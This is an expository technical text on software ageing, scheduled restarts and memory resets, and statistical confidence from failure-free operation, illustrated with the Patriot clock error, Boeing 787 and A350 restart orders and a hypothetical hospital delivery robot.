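Wear justifies an operating-hour limit only if a learned robot's hazard rate rises with use. The rate rises if the robot's memory fills with outdated routes, or if further training gradually damages something it used to do well. If the robot is frozen and has no memory, and the hospital around it doesn't change, the software's hazard rate stays flat and a fresh copy would behave exactly like the old one. The rate may also fall with experience. A robot that learns which doors open outwards and which corridors fill up at visiting time may have fewer collisions in its second year than in its first. Replacing it with an untrained robot after a set number of hours would then bring back the risks of the first year.

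Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for scheduled overhaul: the hazard rate must climb rapidly at an identifiable age, a large proportion of units must survive to that age, and the overhaul must restore the original resistance to failure. Software that deteriorates while running can meet the third condition if a restart clears the state responsible. A robot whose learned system is frozen does not meet it in a changing hospital, even though its hazard rate rises, because an identical replacement would be just as badly matched to the hospital. A new software release may cause early failures, as an overhaul can, because it can introduce undiscovered faults. While nobody knows how the hazard rate behaves, the limit cannot be calculated from a wear curve and must be based on the amount of evidence instead.

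To find out which case holds, a manufacturer needs the software version of every robot, including those that never failed, and the hours each has run since its last reset or update. It also needs the date and circumstances of every failure. It can then divide the failures in each age band by the hours robots spent in that band. If robots in their first 1,000 hours have 10 collisions in 100,000 combined hours, and robots between 3,000 and 4,000 hours have 12 in 40,000, the rate has tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 hours.

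A few failures are not enough to show whether the hazard rate rises with operating hours. If every unit runs until it fails, the standard error of an estimated Weibull shape is about 0.78 times the shape divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 10 failures and an estimated shape of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, so the hazard rate could be falling or rising. With 50 failures and the same estimate, it runs from about 1.2 to 1.8, which indicates wear.

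Pooling robots with different histories can also give the wrong answer. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, examined failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. The pooled data suggested a falling failure rate, but each aircraft had its own constant rate. The same could happen with robots. Suppose half the fleet works in quiet hospitals with a hazard rate of 0.1 per 1,000 hours, half works in crowded ones with a rate of 1, and each robot leaves the study at its first failure. The average rate starts at 0.55. After 2,000 hours most robots in the crowded hospitals have failed, and the average for the survivors is 0.23, although no robot has improved. Such a mixture can also hide real wear.

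The manufacturer should therefore compare robots within similar hospitals and weight their hours by difficulty, as the FAA did for winglets. It should also stagger their starting dates. If every robot starts in January and the hospitals change their lighting in September, the manufacturer cannot use the records to separate the effects of nine months' experience and the new lights. It could make a more direct comparison by running experienced and newly reset robots in the same corridors during the same weeks, assigning them at random.

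Air Tractor could learn about wear before its customers did because its rig compressed 41,364 flight hours into five months. A robot manufacturer could likewise give a copy of its robot several years of simulated experience before the fleet reached that age. The simulation would have to reproduce whatever the robot learns from real patients and staff, which is harder than replaying recorded forces on a wing. The manufacturer would also need a scatter factor, but there is no historical σ for how much identical robots diverge after years on different wards.

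## Mandatory resets of accumulated state

Computer programs can fail because they have run for too long. Counters overflow, rounding errors add up, and programs hold on to memory they no longer need. A restart clears all of this, so some operators have to restart a system at set intervals, much as they replace a motor at an operating-hour limit. The state that ordinary software accumulates is usually worthless, so the only loss is the time the restart takes. In a learned system, the state that a restart clears may include something useful.

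### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran was running but did not engage the missile. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot tracked a missile by predicting where it would appear next, using its speed and the time of the last radar detection. It then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. The computer counted time since start-up in tenths of a second and converted the count using 24-bit numbers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was slightly too short. The error was about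 a ten-millionth of a second per tick, which added up to about a third of a second after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after 8 hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, the limit was 20 hours (8 × 50/20), and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

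The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf it guarded fixed positions. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift at or below 20% and interrupted cover for less than five minutes in total.

The Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February, but did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could run. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without giving a number of hours. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

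The Israelis had found the problem because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared one might cause an unexpected shutdown.

### Restart orders for the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350

Boeing discovered a similar fault in the 787 during laboratory tests, before it caused an accident. Each of the aircraft's generator control units has a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. This matches a counter that ticks every hundredth of a second and overflows at about 2³¹ ticks, or 248.55 days. When its counter overflows, the unit goes into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started together, they would all do this at once, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

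The FAA's order in the Federal Register took effect on 1 May 2015, without the usual period for public comment. Airlines had to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. The FAA estimated that each power-down would take an hour's work and cost $85. An aircraft that missed one power-down but had the next on time would still restart within 240 days, before its counters overflowed.

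The FAA called the order an interim measure. Its replacement, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install new software in all six control units of each aircraft. Airlines had to continue the 120-day power-downs until they had installed it. The installation cost about $425, the same as five power-downs, though some aircraft also needed other updates costing up to $1,360 in labour. The cheap restarts controlled the risk for up to four and a half years while Boeing developed the correction and airlines installed it.

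By then other parts of the 787 had shorter limits. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) followed a report that all three flight control modules, the computers that manage the aircraft's steering surfaces, might reset together after 22 days of continuous power. The Columbian's *Feds require regular rebooting of Dreamliner* reported that the modules could briefly stop working in flight. To prevent this, airlines had to restart them on the ground at least every 21 days, according to AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued*. In October 2020 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order and required new flight control software.

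A third fault was harder for pilots to notice. In March 2020 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) reported that the 787's central computer system might stop checking for out-of-date data after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch then also failed, both pilots could see a false airspeed or altitude with no warning. The FAA again ordered repeated power cycling as an interim measure, at intervals set by Boeing's service bulletin.

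The Airbus A350 had a comparable problem. Some of its electronic systems lost contact with the aircraft's data network in service, and EASA's *AD 2017-0129* (2017) listed effects ranging from reduced redundancy to complete loss of a function. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018), a revision that took effect in July 2019, kept the maximum restart interval at 149 hours and let airlines end the restarts by installing new software.

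| System | Fault possible after | Longest time between restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot range gate | About 20 hours | Users received no figure |
| 787 generator control | 248 days | 120 days |
| 787 flight control | 22 days | 21 days |
| A350 data network | 149 hours | 149 hours |

An overflow limit needs no scatter factor, because every copy of the counter overflows at the same age. It needs a margin only for late or missed restarts, and the A350 order left none. Redundancy does not protect against overflow if all four counters started together, because they will overflow together, whereas four worn generators would be unlikely to fail in the same second.

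Restarts also differ in which components they reset. For the flight control fault, the FAA let airlines cycle the power either to the whole aircraft or only to the three flight control modules. The second option would not have reset the counters in the generator control units.

### Choosing a restart interval

Most software that deteriorates the longer it runs has no exact deadline. Engineers call this deterioration software ageing. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that monitored hundreds of sensors at Fermilab, an American particle-physics laboratory. Its workload was constant, but it used steadily more memory and processor time over fifteen days.

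In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed planned restarts to treat problems that build up while a program runs. Rejuvenation means stopping the program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. The AT&T Bell Labs team used it in a system that collected telephone billing data. They recommended restarting a server when it is least busy. A long calculation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved earlier state, to avoid losing all its work.

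Their model has four states:

- In the robust state, the program has recently started and works normally.
- In the failure-probable state, it still works but has deteriorated enough to fail.
- In the failed state, it is out of service until someone repairs it.
- In the rejuvenation state, it is out of service for a planned restart.

A program moves from robust to failure-probable as it runs. From there it either fails or undergoes a planned restart, and both the repair and the restart return it to the robust state. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, generalised the model and derived the long-run cost per hour. Let t be the time that the operator lets the program run in the failure-probable state, and F(t) the probability that it fails within that time. Then

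C(t) = [Cf F(t) + Cr (1 − F(t))] ÷ [m + a F(t) + b (1 − F(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F(u)) du],

where Cf and Cr are the costs of a failure and a restart, a and b are the hours each takes, and m is the average time in the robust state. This is the age-replacement formula with the robust period and the time out of service added to the denominator. As with the motors, waiting for a set time can be best only if the failure rate rises. If it is constant, the operator should restart as soon as the program enters the failure-probable state, or never.

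The operator must be able to see when the program enters the failure-probable state, but hospital staff usually cannot and can only count the hours since the last restart. The hazard rate rises with those hours even if both transitions occur at constant rates, because a freshly started program has to deteriorate before it can fail.

Suppose that, on average, the delivery robot's navigation program enters the failure-probable state after 200 operating hours and fails after another 100. A failure takes the robot out of service for two hours and a restart for three minutes. The program stays loaded overnight but deteriorates only while the robot is working.

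| Restart | Hours out of service per 1,000 operating hours |
|---|---|
| Every 8 hours (daily) | 6.6 |
| Every 40 hours (weekly) | 2.9 |
| Every 100 hours | 3.7 |
| Never | 6.7 |

The best interval is about 38 hours, so a weekly restart is nearly ideal. A daily restart would keep the robot out of service almost as long as never restarting it would, although far more of that time would be planned. If failures could injure someone, the hospital would weight them more heavily and restart the robot more often.

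A restart can itself be dangerous. Guo and colleagues consider a control computer that passes its urgent tasks to a backup over a network before each restart and takes them back afterwards. If each transfer succeeds with probability ρ, a mission of length L with a restart every T hours succeeds with probability

R = ρ^(2(L/T − 1)) × S(T)^(L/T),

where S(T) is the probability of running for T hours without failure. The best T does not depend on the length of the mission. If the failure rate grows in proportion to running time, as λ(t) = bt, the best interval is

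T = 2√(−ln ρ ÷ b).

With ρ = 0.9999 and b = 0.00000001 per hour squared, T is 200 hours. At that interval the chance of a failure between restarts is about 0.0002, the same as the chance that one of the two transfers around a restart fails. Restarting more often would add more risk from transfers than it would remove from ageing.

Guo and colleagues also describe earlier work on two levels of restart. A cold restart returns the program to the robust state, while a much less demanding warm restart returns it only to the failure-probable state. Dohi and colleagues had a similar doubt about repairs. A repaired program may run without being clean, so their second model adds a restart after every repair. In both cases the cause of the deterioration stays in the code, so the program starts to age again as soon as it runs.

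### Restarts timed against intrusion

A restart can also remove an intruder who has altered the software. The interval between restarts cannot then be based on the expected time to failure, because an attacker can choose when to strike. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, calculate the interval from how long a machine stays safe when the attacker controls it completely.

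The method uses two regions of operation, one inside the other. The outer region contains every combination of position, speed and angle from which the machine's safety controller can recover. The machine starts each cycle in the inner region with its communications on. A timer in protected hardware then cuts the communications and reloads a trusted copy of the software. If the machine has left the inner region, the safety controller brings it back before communications resume. The reload must finish before any command the hardware permits could carry the machine out of the outer region.

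Romagnoli and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The inner region was a tenth as wide as the outer one, and the calculation gave 0.37 seconds. Reloading took 0.1 seconds, which left 0.27 seconds of normal flight per cycle. In one simulated attack the intruder switched off all the propellers, and in another tried to move the drone elsewhere. The drone stayed within the outer region in every test. The system did not have to detect the attacks, because it reloads the software whether or not there is an attack.

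The interval can be longer if the inner region is smaller or the hardware limits the commands more tightly. However, the safety controller takes longer to reach a smaller region, and tighter limits also restrict the legitimate controller. For an interval of 0.37 seconds, the hardware limited the turning forces that tilt the drone to less than a tenth of their full value during normal flight. The method also does not close the attacker's way in, and the drone can complete its mission only if the attacks are not persistent.

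The delivery robot could use this only for a small part of its software. Suppose it keeps at least one metre from people and its hardware limits it to half a metre per second. An intruder could then drive it into a stationary person in two seconds, so the robot would have to finish reloading within that time. A small steering program might reload quickly enough, but a large trained model that takes 30 seconds to load would not. The attacker must also be unable to change the trusted copy, so it cannot include anything the robot has learned since its makers stored it.

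### What a reset means for a learned system

In all these cases, the restart clears state that has no value, such as 248 days of clock ticks or a drone's altered software. But a learned system's accumulated state can contain both faults and useful knowledge, so the operator has to decide how much of it to remove.

| Reset | What it recovers | Useful learning lost | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
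| Clear the context | A fresh start after misleading recent input | Details of the current task | Memory, weights and everything outside the robot |
| Delete or restore memory | Behaviour from before the bad entries | Routes, closures and preferences recorded since | Weights, copies of the entries elsewhere, staff habits |
| Restore earlier weights | Skills that later training damaged | Skills and corrections gained since | Memory, files, other robots, staff habits |
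| Restore everything | The software and data that the assessor examined | Everything the robot has learned since | Files on other computers, other robots, staff habits |

Clearing the context loses the least, but the timing matters, as it did for the 787's flight control modules. A robot that clears its context in a corridor may forget a child who has just stepped behind a trolley, but it loses almost nothing if it does this at its charging point with no task in progress. Clearing the context does not remove errors that the robot has already written to its memory, so those errors will return.

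Restoring an earlier copy of the memory preserves more than deleting the memory entirely, but the copy must date from before the fault. If staff notice a bad habit ten weeks after it began, monthly copies from the last two months will all contain it. Deleting only the entries that cause the habit would preserve even more, if someone can identify them.

No one can do this with weights, so restoring earlier weights removes everything that later training changed, including corrections for known faults. It can also produce an untested combination. If the robot stores its memories as numerical codes produced by the newer network, the older network may misread them.

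Only the last option returns all the robot's software and data to the condition the assessor examined. It does not restore the motors or the building, and it removes security fixes issued since the assessment unless the manufacturer has added them to the stored copy and had the updated copy assessed.

None of these resets affects what the robot has left outside itself. If it saves notes on the hospital's server and reads them at start-up, a memory wipe may last only until the next start-up. Other robots may also have copied its entries and may send them back. Nurses who have learned that the robot always waits at the ward door may walk out in front of it without looking. After a reset it may no longer wait there, and the nurses will not know this until it moves.

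### A memory wipe on the ward

Suppose the robot has learned to cut a corner by the linen store because the space is usually empty when it passes. It has also learned that builders have blocked the corridor to the pharmacy. One day it cuts the corner and brushes against a cleaner, and the hospital then wipes the robot's memory. The next morning the robot takes the corner wide, as it did when new, but it also drives a load of medicines up to the builders' barrier and has to reverse through the people behind it.

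Whether the wipe was worthwhile depends on how long the robot runs before the next one. Suppose it has 0.2 collisions per 1,000 hours with its full memory, and the habit causes half of them. After a wipe, it has 0.6 per 1,000 hours for the first 200 hours, while it relearns the building, and 0.1 after that.

| Memory wipe | Collisions per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 |
| Every 200 hours | 0.60 |
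| Every 500 hours | 0.30 |
| Every 1,000 hours | 0.20 |
| Every 2,000 hours | 0.15 |

At 2,000 hours a year, a yearly wipe would reduce collisions by a quarter, a wipe every six months would make no difference, and a wipe every five or six weeks would triple them. The hospital can reduce collisions after each wipe by keeping checked facts, such as closed corridors and slow lifts, in a separate file and reloading them. If that halved the rate in the first 200 hours to 0.3, wipes would reduce collisions at any interval above 400 hours.

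The figures hold only if the habit does not return before the next wipe. If the corner by the linen store stays empty most of the time, the robot will probably learn to cut it again. A rule in its control software that sets a minimum distance at corners would then work better than repeated wipes, just as new software eventually replaced the 120-day power-downs.

A scheduled reset lowers risk when the harmful state builds up slowly compared with the time between resets, the reset clears all of it, and the robot can do without whatever else is erased or recover it quickly. An overflowing counter meets all three conditions. A learned memory meets them only if it becomes harmful with use, which experiments on long sessions and stored memory can test. A reset raises risk if most of what it removes was preventing accidents, if it happens while people depend on the robot, or if the people nearby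 still expect the old behaviour.

A reset can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Before wiping the robot's memory, the hospital should save a copy where the robot cannot read it. The manufacturer can then look for the entries that led to the collision and check whether other robots in the fleet have them too.

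## How much future operation a safe record supports

Limited evidence can justify a time limit even for a system that never deteriorates. Suppose the hospital freezes the delivery robot's software, gives it no memory and replaces its motors on schedule. The robot then works for 1,000 hours without injuring anyone. Its accident rate is the same as on its first day, but nobody knows what that rate is. A robot that injures someone every 3,000 hours on average would have a 72% chance of completing those 1,000 hours without injuring anyone.

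### Even odds for the next thousand hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much an assessor can conclude from failure-free operation. Suppose the failure rate λ is constant and the assessor, who knows nothing else about the system, treats every value of λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ gets through t hours without failure with probability e^(−λt), so a clean record makes the high rates less plausible. Averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance of surviving another T hours:

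P(no failure in the next T hours) = ∫ e^(−λ(t+T)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + T).

After 1,000 clean hours, the robot has an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without an accident. The hospital can be 95% sure only of the next 53 hours, and 99% sure of the next 10. To be 95% sure of a year's operation (2,000 hours) without an accident, it would need 38,000 clean hours, which would take the robot 19 years to accumulate. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, call the 50:50 result a weak conclusion, although it describes the most favourable situation, in which representative testing has produced no failures.

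Aviation needs far more than this. Its best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flight hours in total. By the formula, a system would need 900 million hours without a failure before anyone could be 90% sure that it would complete another 100 million without one.

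Even when faults are fixed as they are found, the expected time to the next failure tends to grow more slowly than total testing time. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

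### A short first term, then a longer one

Airliners enter service anyway, and Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why this can be reasonable. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software in its most critical class, Level A, and 26 for Level D. Most of the work consists of checking requirements and code, which does not measure a failure rate. In their account, meeting more objectives makes an assessor more confident that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. The chance of completing n flights without failure is then

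p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)ⁿ.

The term p_nf is the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults. Fault-free software completes any number of flights without a dangerous failure, so this term does not shrink as n grows. The software has a dangerous fault with probability 1 − p_nf, and p_F|f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. Faulty software completes n flights without failure with probability (1 − p_F|f)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. If p_nf is 0.9 and p_F|f is 0.001, the chance of no failure is 99% for 100 flights, 94% for 1,000 and 90% for 10,000 or more.

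Besides a high probability that the system is fault-free (p_nf), the manufacturer needs evidence that any remaining fault would seldom cause a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider avionics that have a 90% chance of being fault-free but, if faulty, would fail on one flight in a hundred. They expect most people would find this unacceptable.

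Flight tests can supply some of that evidence. The aircraft of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, while tests before certification might provide 1,000. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. This is a reconstruction of how certifiers reason, since type certificates do not expire after six months. Rushby and colleagues proposed to test it by asking certifiers whether it is plausible.

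### The worst case behind a clean record

The survival formula needs a value for p_F|f, which nobody knows. An assessor using ordinary Bayesian inference would have to assign a probability to every possible value before seeing the record. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this well. People learn to judge probabilities from frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. A software expert sees few products and rarely learns how reliable the best ones were.

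In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, then uses whichever complete set of prior beliefs consistent with them gives the lowest confidence. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the only stated belief is P, the prior probability that the system is fault-free. They prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single chance of failure per demand, q. The worst value of q is intermediate, because a faulty system with a large q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a tiny q would hardly ever fail in future.

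For a future period as long as the past one, let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through one period without failing. The confidence that the next period will also be free of failures is

[P + (1 − P)x²] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x] = (a + x²)/(a + x), with a = P/(1 − P).

Setting the slope to zero gives x² + 2ax − a = 0, so the worst x is √(a² + a) − a. Since a = x² + 2ax at that point, the numerator a + x² equals 2x(a + x), and the confidence is simply 2x:

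worst-case confidence = 2(√(a² + a) − a).

With P = 0.82, a is 4.56, the worst x is 0.475 and the confidence is 95%. Out of 1,000 different designs, 820 would then be fault-free and 180 faulty. About 86 of the faulty ones would get through the first period, leaving 906 designs with a clean record. About 45 of these 906, or 5%, would fail in the second period, which is why the confidence is 95%.

| Prior probability that the system is fault-free | Worst-case confidence in an equal future period |
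|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 83% |
| 0.82 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The first row shows that a more cautious answer than the 50:50 result is possible. The 50:50 result depends on treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and an assessor who makes no assumption about them cannot conclude anything from the record alone.

A prior that looks pessimistic can also produce false confidence. Suppose an assessor gives the system a 50% chance of being fault-free and, if it is faulty, treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A faulty system would then fail on half of its demands on average, so 1,000 demands without a failure seem almost to rule out a fault. The calculated probability of no failures in the next 1,000 demands is 99.95%, compared with 83% in the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of conservatism deceptive.

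### The confidence horizon

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from the confidence that a decision maker requires and works out how much future operation the record supports, which is called the confidence horizon. Claiming that a system is safe enough over that horizon is more modest than claiming a proven accident rate. Classical statistics would require 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that self-driving cars match the average American driver, but a regulator deciding about the next six months does not have to settle that question.

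Under the worst-case method, the horizon is a fixed multiple, k, of the accident-free operation so far. The table lists the P needed for each k.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
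| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the last row, P is almost as high as the confidence required. Anyone who wants that confidence for a hundred times the past operation must therefore have been nearly that confident before the system started work.

With these multiples, each term can be longer than the last. If the hospital can defend P = 0.82 and the robot has completed 1,000 supervised hours without an accident, the first term can be 1,000 hours, or six months. If the robot completes that term without an accident, its record reaches 2,000 hours and supports a second term of a year. After a second term without an accident, the third can last two years. Without any prior knowledge, the first term would be 53 hours and each later one only about 5% longer than the last, so the hospital would have to renew the authorisation 14 times to double the record.

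Each term in the first schedule carries an accident risk of up to 5%, but the total risk cannot exceed 18%, however many terms follow, because the robot had an 82% chance of being fault-free at the start and a fault-free robot never causes an accident. By comparison, ten independent risks of 5% would give a 40% chance of at least one accident. Without prior knowledge, the total risk has no such limit, and the chance of going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 without an accident is one half, whether the hospital authorises the time at once or in 14 short terms. Renewal helps only because the hospital can stop using the robot after an accident or a warning sign.

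The multiple k applies to hours of operation, and a growing fleet uses up hours faster. If a factory adds robots at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. A horizon of k times the past operation ends when the total reaches k + 1 times its present value, which takes √(k + 1) times the period so far. In calendar time the horizon is therefore

(√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began.

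With P = 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, k is 5. One accident-free year then supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about 1.45 years for a fleet that grows through production at a constant rate, whatever that rate is.

A sudden increase in the number of vehicles shortens the horizon sharply. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer runs five vehicles for two years and then starts to add ten a month. The five vehicles alone would have a horizon of ten years, but the new production reduces it to about ten months. If the manufacturer instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. An authority could therefore limit the number of vehicles as well as the term of the authorisation.

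### What the calculation takes for granted

A safe record supports predictions about future use only if that use resembles past use. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter safety from summer driving, and point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will work. Likewise, a thousand daytime hours of safe operation on a surgical ward provide little evidence about safety on a dementia ward at night. The calculation also treats trips as independent, which is only roughly true, though they accept the approximation if accidents are rare.

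The record must also be complete. If staff report only half of all accidents, 1,000 hours without a report count as only 500 accident-free hours. The robot's chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours then drops from one in two to one in three. With P = 0.82, the worst-case confidence drops from 95% to 92%.

Missing detail causes subtler errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software such as a monitor that either allows or overrides a self-driving car's next move. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should, and some logs do not record which of these happened. They find that assessments using such logs can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. A hospital would have the same problem if it counted the times its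 robot stopped needlessly and the times it missed a person under one heading. Correct logs are also hard to produce, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done.

P, the probability that the system is fault-free, is the hardest input to defend. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for it: a developer's earlier products that appear to have been fault-free, and verification methods known to catch a high share of faults. Neither gives certainty, since a product with a long clean history may still contain a fault. Littlewood and Wright modelled the first kind of evidence and found that even excellent records raised confidence in a new product only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that developers still did not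 collect the evidence that would help most, such as how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

A claim that a learned component has a substantial chance of being completely free of faults is seldom credible. The robot's person detector, for example, will surely miss someone eventually. Bishop and colleagues see two ways around this. One is to rest the claim on a simple safety monitor, such as a laser scanner that stops the vehicle when an obstacle is too close, because engineers may be able to verify it thoroughly. However, they note that estimating how well a monitor protects a particular vehicle requires studying that vehicle, because its behaviour determines which dangers the monitor has to handle.

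The other way is to replace "fault-free" with "very unlikely to fail". Suppose the manufacturer is 82% confident that the robot's accident rate is at most one per million hours. Over a 1,000-hour term, that rate adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so the earlier calculation is still a good approximation. But at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots working two million hours a year would have about two accidents in the first year. The approximation can therefore justify a term for one robot or a small pilot fleet, but not for the whole fleet.

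A single accident reduces the probability that the system is fault-free to zero, and the worst-case method then gives no confidence in future operation. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches how people react when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to withdraw it and either correct the fault or show that the design was not to blame. That reaction is less suitable for a large fleet of cars that are acceptably safe but not perfect. Bishop and colleagues concede that their method does not cover the stage when such a fleet has had accidents, but too few to estimate a rate.

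### Learning restarts the count

The calculation also requires the chance of failure to stay the same, but learning can raise or lower it, so the 1,000 failure-free hours are evidence only about the software as it was during them. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even with ordinary repairs, a bad one can increase unreliability by any amount, and they saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure from the repair. Bishop and colleagues add that attempts to remove defects from a machine-learning system may make its failure probability rise and fall without lasting improvement.

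Gated learning leaves time to build a new record between releases. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 robots, releases new software every month and can defend P = 0.92 for each release. If 20 of the robots run a release for a month before the others, they collect about 3,300 hours of operation. A clean pilot then supports five times that, about 16,700 hours, or one month's work for all 100 robots. The pilot robots must work on representative wards, and the P for each release must come from fresh verification rather than from the success of the previous release.

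A robot that learns online has no period in which its behaviour stays the same. If it learns during every work shift, the version that starts work in the morning has no operating record of its own. Memory causes the same problem when it changes what the robot does. On a strict reading, a continuously changing system's safe record supports no future operation unless someone can connect the old record to the new behaviour.

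### Reusing a record after a change

IEC 61508 accepts past operation as proof only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider it reasonable to object that this rule discards relevant evidence, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. Their method lets an assessor use some of that evidence by stating a probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

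In one example, an assessor of self-driving cars wants 95% confidence that a new version causes at most one fatality per 100 million miles, and is already 90% confident that each version meets a target a hundred times stricter. If the assessor used no earlier version's record, the new version would need to drive 75.5 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is also 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, a long enough fatality-free record from the old version can reduce the miles the new version needs, in some cases to zero.

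More evidence from the old version does not always help. If the old version has a very short record, the calculation requires more than 75.5 million miles from the new one. In three variants that Salako and colleagues compare, the benefit peaks at 460 to 530 million old-version miles and then declines, until an enormous clean record makes the new version harder to approve. The worst-case prior includes the strange belief that if the old version was extremely good, the new one is just bad enough to miss its target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject this belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. The assessor can remove the effect only with evidence for a further, more specific belief about how the two versions are related.

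The size of φ matters too. When the assessor was 90% confident that each version met the stricter target, raising φ to 80% brought no benefit, but raising it to 95% could reduce the miles needed. Salako and colleagues would base φ on history, including how often similar changes have reduced safety. If 4 of a robot manufacturer's last 40 releases turned out less safe than their predecessors, a φ much above 90% would be hard to defend.

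Some changes give stronger grounds for trusting the new version than a track record does. If engineers add an independent monitor whose only action is to stop the robot in dangerous situations, the new version should fail only where the old one would also have failed. The same can't be assumed after retraining, because the network may lose abilities it had before.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply similar reasoning to a change in surroundings in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026). They consider an autonomous vehicle that drives in the same city through the winter and then the summer. The share of driving scenarios with adverse conditions falls from 14% to 9%, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. They want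 to support the claim that its failure rate in summer is at most one in 1,000.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The old evidence keeps roughly an eighth of its value in this example, and its benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. A hospital could use the same method when moving a robot whose software has not changed to a quieter ward. It could not use these figures for a retrained robot, because the researchers keep the vehicle's software fixed and leave software updates to future work.

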